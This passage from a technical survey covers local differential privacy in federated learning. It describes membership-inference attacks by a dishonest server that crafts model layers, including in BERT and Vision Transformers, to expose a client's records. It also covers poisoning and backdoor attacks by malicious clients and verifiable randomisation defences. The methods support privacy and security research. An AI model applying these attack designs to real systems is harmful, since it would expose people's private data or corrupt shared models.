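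The value of 4.07 is an average of ten estimates without confidence limits, so it doesn't mean that the collusion broke the guarantee. In 10,000 trials at ε = 4, the attacker makes only about 90 errors of each kind, and the formula uses whichever of the two terms happens to be larger. This raises the average estimate by about 0.06, nearly all of the excess over 4.

The strongest tests are artificial because they have a client help the attacker identify its own gradient, which a real client has no reason to do. Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that designers who rule out such manipulation, or add a shuffler or secure aggregation, might accept a larger nominal ε. For example, a nominal ε of 8 might amount to a measured ε of about 1 against an untrusted shuffler.

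That suggestion assumes that attackers won't find a better method. The gap between 0.94 and 4 comes from the gradients honest clients compute, which depend on the model the server sends. A dishonest server can design a model that makes two datasets easy to distinguish without the client's help.

### A model built to recognise one record

Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, built such a model by training a single neuron to respond only to one target record. The client computes its gradients as usual. If the neuron's gradient is non-zero, something in the client's data activated it, and the server concludes that the data includes the target. To handle local noise, the server trains the neuron on many noisy copies of the target. They also note that clients usually rely on the server to choose the randomiser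 and ε, which a dishonest server could exploit.

Two of the same researchers took part in a later study that replaces the training with a formula and proves how well the attack works. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models*, define the attack as a game:

1. A client draws n records. A fair coin decides whether the target T is one of them or a record from outside the client's data.
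2. The client randomises each record separately with an ε-LDP mechanism.
3. The server, which knows T and the general distribution of the data, chooses the model and all its parameters.
4. The client computes gradients on its noisy records and sends them to the server, which guesses whether T was among the originals.

One version of the attack uses two fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the layer before. The first layer calculates how far a record X is from T in each coordinate. A neuron in the second layer adds up these distances and outputs

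max(τ − ‖X − T‖₁, 0),

where ‖X − T‖₁ is the total distance and τ is a threshold set by the server. If T is (3, 5) and τ is 1, the neuron outputs 1 for the record (3, 5). For (4, 7) the total distance is 3, so it outputs 0. The gradient of the neuron's offset is non-zero only if at least one record lies within τ of the target. Without noise, the server is always right.

With noise, the attack can fail in two ways. The target's noisy copy may land too far from T, or another record's noisy copy may land close to it. Let P be the probability that a noisy copy leaves the neighbourhood of its original, and let d be the number of values the randomiser can output. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the server's advantage is at least

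1 − P · (n + d − 1)/(d − 1).

For the many-valued version of the noisy bit described earlier, which sends the true value with probability e^ε/(e^ε + d − 1), this becomes

(e^ε − n)/(e^ε + d − 1).

With 64 records and 100 possible values, the guaranteed advantage is 0.95 at ε = 8 and 0.68 at ε = 6. At ε = 4 the formula is negative and guarantees nothing. The guarantee is also weak for richer data. With a million possible values, the guaranteed advantage is 0.003 at ε = 8, and reaching 0.9 would take an ε of about 16. The theorem covers any LDP mechanism, but the strength of its guarantee depends heavily on P.

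### The attention version

The other version targets self-attention, a component of transformers. A Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers. Self-attention replaces each patch's list with a weighted mixture of all the lists. With suitable parameters, the mixture is almost entirely the patch's own list, so the layer acts as a memory that returns whatever patch it receives.

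The server sets up two such memories and makes one of them ignore the direction of the target patch. For an ordinary patch, both return nearly the same result. For the target patch, the memory that ignores its direction has nothing to match and returns the average of all the patches, while the other returns the target. The next layer responds only if the two results differ by more than a threshold, so a non-zero gradient again reveals the target. The attack fails when the noise is so strong that the noisy patches can't be distinguished from their average.

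Nguyen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the advantage here as well:

P_proj + P_proj^(2nN) − P_box − 1,

where N is the number of patches per image. P_proj is the probability that two independent noisy patches are almost perpendicular, and P_box is the probability that a noisy patch lies close to the average. Because of the exponent, the bound is useful only if P_proj is extremely close to 1. With ten images of 49 patches, the exponent is 980, so a P_proj of 0.999 reduces the second term to 0.38. The theorem also assumes that patches are independent of each other, which isn't true of neighbouring parts of a photograph. The experiments are better evidence for this version than the theorem is.

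### Success rates and the limit set by ε

Nguyen and colleagues tested the fully connected attack on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ResNet-18, a standard image network, turned each photograph into 512 numbers, and the client applied one of four LDP mechanisms to them. The server tuned its threshold beforehand on simulated noisy data. With 64 photographs per client, the attack's success rate was near 100% as ε approached 6.

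In tests on Vision Transformers with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attention attack's success rate approached 100% from about ε = 3. Changing the number of images per batch from 10 to 40 made little difference.

The same paper proves that no attack in the game can have an advantage above (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), the limit already derived for the noisy bit, so these results do not show that LDP failed. When the target is equally likely to be present or absent, this limit allows a success rate of up to e^ε/(e^ε + 1). It also applies to a malicious server, because anything the server's model does with the already noisy records is post-processing.

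The table compares the limit with results for BERT, a language model, averaged over four text datasets. RAPPOR encodes a value as a string of bits and randomises the bits, and "k-ary response" is the mechanism in the formula above.

| ε | Highest success rate allowed | Fully connected attack, k-ary response | Attention attack, k-ary response | Fully connected attack, RAPPOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
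| 2 | 88.1% | 59% | 55% | 61% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 86% | 56% | 61% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 99% | 86% | 81% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 100% (rounded) | 99% | 98% |

At ε = 8, the guarantee allows near-certain identification. At ε = 2, the attacks' success rates are well below the limit, though a better attack might come closer. These rates assume the server starts with even odds. A server that starts with a low prior ends up less certain, as with the noisy bit.

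The Vision Transformer result needs explanation because ε = 3 allows a success rate of at most 95.3%. In those tests, the client added noise to each patch separately, and each image had 49 patches for CIFAR-10 and 144 for ImageNet. If ε is 3 for each patch, composition gives an ε of 147 or 432 for the whole image, which allows practically perfect identification. The experiment therefore shows only that ε = 3 per patch does not protect the whole image at ε = 3. LDP-FL had the same problem, with ε adding up across weights instead of patches.

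On CIFAR-10, the model lost at least 20% of its accuracy when the BitRand mechanism kept the attack's success rate below 80%. Vision Transformers lost a lot of accuracy at ε = 3, and the attack still worked. Guaranteeing that no possible attack succeeds more than 80% of the time requires a record-level ε of at most ln 4, or about 1.4. Lowering that limit to 60% requires an ε of about 0.4.

These accuracy losses don't directly apply to systems such as DDP-SA. The clients here randomised every record before using it, even though a client can already see its own records. A client that instead adds noise once to the sum of its clipped gradients can give each record the same ε with much less noise overall. The attack would still matter, because a server could try to design a model in which the target record moves one parameter's gradient by the full clipping threshold and other records don't affect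 that gradient, which is the worst case assumed in the calculations for DDP-SA.

Secure aggregation would hide the individual gradients these attacks need, but Nguyen and colleagues say a dishonest server can first bypass it with methods such as model inconsistency. A simulation proof against semi-honest adversaries doesn't cover this case, because a server that sends rigged models isn't semi-honest.

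### Tests from 2026

*Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) estimates privacy with an attack in which all clients but one pool what they know and try to tell which of two datasets the remaining client holds. It compares three training methods by this estimate and by accuracy. Such estimates help rank methods under the same attack, but they can't replace a proven ε.

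A contest organised by NIST, the US standards agency, provided an independent test. Four clients trained models to predict the colour of soybean seed coats from 125,767 gene variants. The organisers released versions trained without differential privacy and versions trained with it at ε = 200 and ε = 10, both with δ = 10^(−5). The clients added noise to their gradients during training, so the guarantee applied to individual records. Contestants played a malicious server that could query each client's trained model and colluded with one client.

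de Carvalho Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, describes the entry with the best overall score for membership inference. It first trained seven simple classifiers to guess membership from a model's predictions. Their training labels were poor. For the accomplice, only 13 of the 23 records that the attack labelled as members really were members. A further classifier then learned from the accomplice's true membership list how to combine the seven guesses with the model's error on each record.

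The entry ranked first against the models without privacy and those at ε = 200. At ε = 200, it could still detect some members after a simpler attack had stopped working. The guarantee allows this, because ε = 200 permits probability ratios of about 10^87. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because the data had so many gene variants and so few plants that the models could easily memorise their training records.

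The attack grew weaker as ε fell, but the bound at ε = 10 doesn't account for this, because it still permits a success rate of 99.995% at even odds. The plants' protection at that setting came from the noise's effect on this particular attack, and a stronger attack could do better without breaking the guarantee.

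## Clients that misreport their noise or their data

A dishonest client usually wants to distort the server's result, not to learn anyone's data. A proof against semi-honest adversaries doesn't cover such a client, because it assumes every client runs the randomiser on its true data and sends the output.

When each client adds its own noise, a client that skips this step gives up only its own privacy. If Alice sends her raw bit, the server learns it, but everyone else's reports still satisfy ε-LDP. (This isn't true when clients share the job of adding noise to a total, as the collusion figures for Distributed HDMM showed.) The accuracy of the result is less well protected, because each report is a single 0 or 1 and the server can't tell whether a randomiser produced it or the client chose it.

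### How far one report moves the estimate

To correct for the noise, the server estimates the share of ill clients as (r − q)/(p − q), where r is the share of 1s it received. The division magnifies every report. If one of n clients changes its report from 0 to 1, r rises by 1/n and the estimate rises by

(1/n) · (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Changing a client's true bit from 0 to 1 raises the true share by 1/n. A report has 2.16 times the weight of a raw value at ε = 1 and 4.08 times at ε = 0.5, so stronger privacy makes manipulation easier.

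Honest reports are magnified too, but some raise the estimate and others lower it. On average, a healthy client adds nothing to the estimate if it follows the protocol, and 1/n if it runs the randomiser on a false 1. If it skips the randomiser and always sends a 1, it adds e^ε/(e^ε − 1) times 1/n, which is 1.58/n at ε = 1 and 2.54/n at ε = 0.5.

The table supposes that 1% of the clients are healthy but always report a 1.

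| ε | Weight of one report | Shift in the estimate | Random error, 10,000 clients | Random error, 1,000,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.0 | 10.5 points | 10.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 0.5 | 4.08 | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 0.2 points |
| 1 | 2.16 | 1.6 points | 1.0 points | 0.1 points |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.0 points | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |

If these clients lied about their bits but ran the randomiser correctly, the shift would be one point in every row. If the share of clients who cheat stays the same, recruiting more clients reduces the random error but not the shift. For small ε, the shift exceeds the random error once more than about √n of the n clients cheat, which is 100 out of 10,000 or, a smaller share, 1,000 out of a million.

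Could a cleverer estimator avoid this? Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, prove that it can't for any non-interactive protocol, meaning one in which clients don't adapt their messages to earlier ones. Suppose half the clients are ill and m of the n clients cheat. The server can't distinguish this from an honest population in which the share of ill clients differs from one half by an amount on the order of

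(1/ε) · (1/√n + m/n).

LDP makes each message nearly independent of the client's data, so even a large change in the data causes only a small change in the distribution of messages. To be accurate, the server's estimate must therefore be highly sensitive to small changes in that distribution, including those that cheating clients cause.

### Many possible values

The problem is worse when clients choose from a long list. Suppose each client holds one of 100 products and reports it with the many-valued version of the noisy bit at ε = 1. An attacker who controls 1% of the clients wants to promote a product that 1% of the others hold. The estimate rises by about one percentage point if the attacker's clients claim to hold the product and run the randomiser, but by 59 points if they skip the randomiser and send the product's name directly.

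Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Preventing Output-Manipulation in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism*, summarise the formulas behind these figures, which come from an attack by Xiaoyu Cao and colleagues. Here an honest report names the true product only 2.7% of the time, so the server multiplies small differences in the counts by about 59. (The paper's text says that the gap between the two attacks is most remarkable at higher privacy budgets, but in its formulas the gap shrinks as ε grows.)

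Other protocols limit the damage better. Cheu and colleagues show that, for a list of d values, an attacker who controls m of the n clients can distort the estimated distribution by about m√d/(εn) under any protocol, up to a logarithmic factor, and that a simple protocol roughly holds the distortion to that amount. Ignoring constants, an attacker with about 1% of the clients at ε = 1 could distort the estimate by on the order of 10 percentage points for a list of 100 products, and could make it useless for a dictionary of 10,000 words.

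Averages of gradients are less vulnerable to manipulation. Cheu and colleagues' best protocol limits the distortion to about m/(εn), up to logarithmic factors, however many parameters the model has. But they find that popular protocols for most tasks are much easier to manipulate than the best ones, even when both are equally accurate with honest clients.

### Poisoning a federated model

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, tested attacks meant to ruin the trained model in two types of protocol. In LDPSGD and PrivateFL, clients clip their gradients and add noise during local training, then upload the resulting model. The server places no limits on the uploaded values. In LDP-FL, clients randomise the weights themselves, and the server can reject any value other than the two permitted.

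The simplest attack reverses training, so that the client's model gets worse at its task instead of better. This requires no knowledge of the other clients. An attacker who knows how many clients there are can do more. It trains one model normally to estimate what honest clients will send, trains a bad model as its target, and computes the upload that would turn the average into the target:

upload = (N · target − (N − n) · estimate)/n,

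where n of the N clients are malicious. With 2 malicious clients out of 20, suppose the estimate for one weight is 0.03 and the target is −0.05. Each malicious client uploads −0.77, and the average of all 20 values is −0.05.

The table gives the share of pictures of clothing that the final model misclassified. With ten types of clothing, guessing gives 90%.

| Attack by 2 of 20 clients | LDPSGD, ε = 13 in total | LDP-FL, ε = 1 per weight |
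|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 19% |
| Random uploads | 40% | 55% |
| Reversed training, with the noise | 56% | 48% |
| Reversed training, without the noise | 55% | 87% |
| Computed upload, with the noise | 90% | 89% |
| Computed upload, without the noise | 90% | 88% |

Skipping the noise made a large difference only for reversed training in LDP-FL, possibly because it lets each report move the average further. The two attackers can shift an averaged model weight by at most 0.2r if they run the randomiser, where r is half the width of the permitted range. They can shift it by 0.32r if they directly send the more distant of the randomiser's two possible outputs.

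The computed upload doesn't depend on LDP, since the same arithmetic works on an average without noise, so these results don't show how much of the damage LDP causes. In LDPSGD, the version "with the noise" also breaks the protocol, because the attacker adds noise to the target and then scales the result up. In LDP-FL, by contrast, the attacker computes false weights and then runs the randomiser correctly on them, which was enough to destroy the model.

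Wang and colleagues then tried two defences. Multi-Krum scores each upload by its distance from its nearest neighbours and averages only the most central ones, 10 of the 20 here. The trimmed mean drops the five highest and five lowest values of each parameter, which isn't practical for LDP-FL's two-valued reports. With 3 of 20 clients malicious, Multi-Krum kept the error on clothing within about a point of normal in nearly every case. The exception was reversed training against LDPSGD, which raised the error to 31%. The trimmed mean did worse, with errors between 30% and 56%.

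These attackers ignored the defence. A better-informed attacker intercepts the honest clients' noisy uploads and keeps its own upload as close to their centre as the closest honest upload is. Against Multi-Krum, this raised the error of LDPSGD and PrivateFL above 60% with 15% of clients malicious. With LDP-FL, the attack needed 20% to 25% of clients on digits and clothing, but only 5% to 10% on colour photographs. Against the trimmed mean, 15% of clients could raise the error on digits to 90%.

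Lowering ε helped the attackers. At ε = 0.75, controlling 5% to 10% of the clients was enough for highly effective attacks on LDPSGD and PrivateFL, even with the defences in place. Wider noise probably spreads out the honest uploads, which makes a malicious one harder to distinguish. Wang and colleagues also report that LDP-FL trained normally at ε = 0.674 but failed at 0.673. The two settings change the size of the reported weights by only about 0.1%, so this threshold probably reflects the particular training set-up and is a poor guide to choosing ε elsewhere.

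### Local noise as a defence against backdoors

An earlier study, *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2022), found that local noise could protect a model from malicious clients. It tested backdoors, which make a model misbehave on chosen inputs while it otherwise works normally. The attacker turned one corner pixel of its training images white and labelled every such image as a zero. In each round, 24 of the 2,400 clients took part, including one attacker.

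Without a defence, the final model misclassified 88% of the altered images. When all clients, including the attacker, added local noise at ε = 3, that share fell to 10%, but the model's accuracy on ordinary digits also fell, from 92% to 62%. At ε = 7.5, accuracy was 82% and the backdoor worked 47% of the time.

For local noise, Naseri and colleagues' results on digits don't support their conclusion that differential privacy defends against backdoors better than earlier methods. Limiting the length of each client's update to 3, without adding noise, cut the backdoor's success rate to 7% and left accuracy at about 90%. Their headline comparison uses a looser limit of 5, which cut the success rate only to 37%. The limit of 3 alone gives no privacy, but a designer who only wants to stop backdoors would do better with it.

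The defence also depends on the attackers adding noise. When they skipped it and the other clients added it, the backdoor worked better than with no defence. Naseri and colleagues explain that noise and clipping restrict what honest clients can contribute, so a client that skips both has more influence on the average.

Wang and colleagues took LDPSGD from this 2022 study, but the two studies found opposite effects of lowering ε, partly because their attackers had different goals. A backdoor works only if the model learns an extra association, and noise hinders that along with the rest of training. An attacker who just wants the model to fail benefits when noise is already making training difficult. The 2025 experiments also had more attackers, 2 in 20 clients instead of 1 in 24, and many of them scaled up their uploads or skipped the noise. The 2022 result is therefore evidence about backdoors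 from clients that add the prescribed noise, and it doesn't extend to malicious clients in general.

### Proving that the randomiser ran

Software on a client's device can't be trusted to add noise if the client controls the device. Kato and colleagues instead make each client prove that it ran the randomiser. In their ideal world, a trusted party runs the randomiser and the client never learns which result the server received, so it can't back out because it dislikes the result.

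Their protocol replaces the trusted party with a list of locked entries. Take the noisy bit at ε = ln 3, which is true three times out of four:

1. The client makes a list of four bits in random order. If its bit is 1, three entries are 1 and one is 0. If its bit is 0, three are 0 and one is 1.
2. It locks each entry in a commitment, which the server can't read and the client can't later change, and sends the list.
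3. The server picks a position at random. Using a technique called oblivious transfer, it opens that entry and no other, and the client doesn't learn which one it opened.
4. The client proves that every entry is a 0 or a 1, and that the four entries add up to either 1 or 3, without revealing which.

The opened entry matches the client's bit with probability 3/4, so the server has received an ordinary noisy bit. A client that wants to force a 1 would have to lock four 1s, but these add up to 4, so the proof fails. The server can't gain by choosing which entry to open, because the client shuffled the list.

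Other values of ε need longer lists, and some can only be approximated. For a target of ε = 1, a list of 100 with 73 true entries gives ε = 0.995. Kato and colleagues round ε down so that the guarantee still holds.

The proof is much larger than the report. When the client chooses among many values, its proof needs one piece for every combination of list entry and possible value. A list of 1,000 entries with 100 possible values requires 100,000 pieces, while the report would fit in seven bits. In tests at ε = 1, traffic and running time generally grew with the number of values and the length of the list. Kato and colleagues consider this overhead acceptable for collecting statistics. An earlier version of *VDDP* reduces this overhead, using up to 5,000 times less communication than the previous method.

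Federated training would need many such proofs. A client in LDP-FL sends one noisy bit per weight, so with 10,000 weights and a list of 100 entries for each, it would have to lock a million entries every round.

### Proofs for noise added by servers

The current version of *VDDP* covers systems where clients split their data into shares and several servers add the noise. A separate verifier, such as an outside auditor, checks everyone's work and follows the protocol, but may try to learn the clients' data. The correctness guarantee holds no matter how many clients and servers are malicious, but a client has privacy only if at least one server that holds its shares is honest.

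The protocol has to stop servers from choosing convenient noise. Checking each server's noise separately isn't enough, because two servers could draw r and −r, each with the right distribution, and the noise would cancel in the total. *VDDP* therefore has the server and the verifier choose the randomness together:

1. Each client commits to its shares, sends them to the servers, and proves to the verifier that its data have a valid form.
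2. Each server commits to a secret random seed. Only then does the verifier announce a random seed of its own for that server.
3. The server adds the two seeds and uses the sum to generate its noise. It adds this noise to the total of the accepted clients' shares.
4. The server publishes the result with a proof that it used the committed shares and the correct seed.
5. The verifier adds up the results that pass. If a server fails, the verifier also drops the clients whose data it can no longer reconstruct.

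Suppose the two seeds are added, wrapping around at 100. If the server commits to 62 and the verifier then draws 85, the noise comes from seed 47. The server couldn't steer the result because every sum was equally likely when it committed, and the verifier can't work out the noise because it never sees the 62. The verifier also draws an independent seed for each server, which prevents two servers from arranging for their noise to cancel.

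The noise is a whole-number version of Laplace noise, which the server builds one binary digit at a time. An earlier method with binomial noise took more than 30 minutes to handle a single number at ε = 0.001. The new proofs are 50 to about 4,000,000 times faster to generate, with the largest gains at small ε, though some of the slowest times for the older method are estimates. The proofs are faster mainly because the server has to prove a smaller computation. For a count, the size of this computation used to grow with 1/ε and now grows roughly with a power of log(1/ε).

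These timings cover only the servers' proofs. How long a client's proof takes depends on what counts as valid data. The method applies to sums and counts, and the paper leaves discrete Gaussian noise as an open problem.

### False inputs

A client that holds a 0 can commit to a 1, build a correct list for a 1, and pass every check in the protocol of Kato and colleagues. No improvement to the cryptography can prevent this, because the client does exactly what an honest client with a 1 would do. The server's view therefore has the same distribution in both cases, and any test would reject the lying client and an honest client with a 1 equally often.

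A client can tell the same lie in the ideal world, because the trusted party randomises whatever value it receives and has no other information about the client's health. Kato and colleagues list false inputs, refusing to take part and quitting early as actions that even a protocol secure against malicious parties can't prevent.

A proof can exclude impossible data. In *VDDP*, the verifier can reject a bank transaction dated 221 BC, but it can't reject a plausible transaction that never happened. A designer could also require the data to be signed, for example a test result signed by the laboratory that tested the client. The server would then rely on the laboratory to be honest and on the client not to submit someone else's result.

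Forcing clients to run the randomiser still reduces the damage. In the example with 100 products, it cuts the attacker's gain from 59 percentage points to 1. With a single bit at ε = 1, it cuts the shift only from 1.6 points to 1. It would not have protected the LDP-FL model in the experiment on pictures of clothing, where two clients ran the randomiser correctly on made-up weights and raised the error from 19% to 89%.
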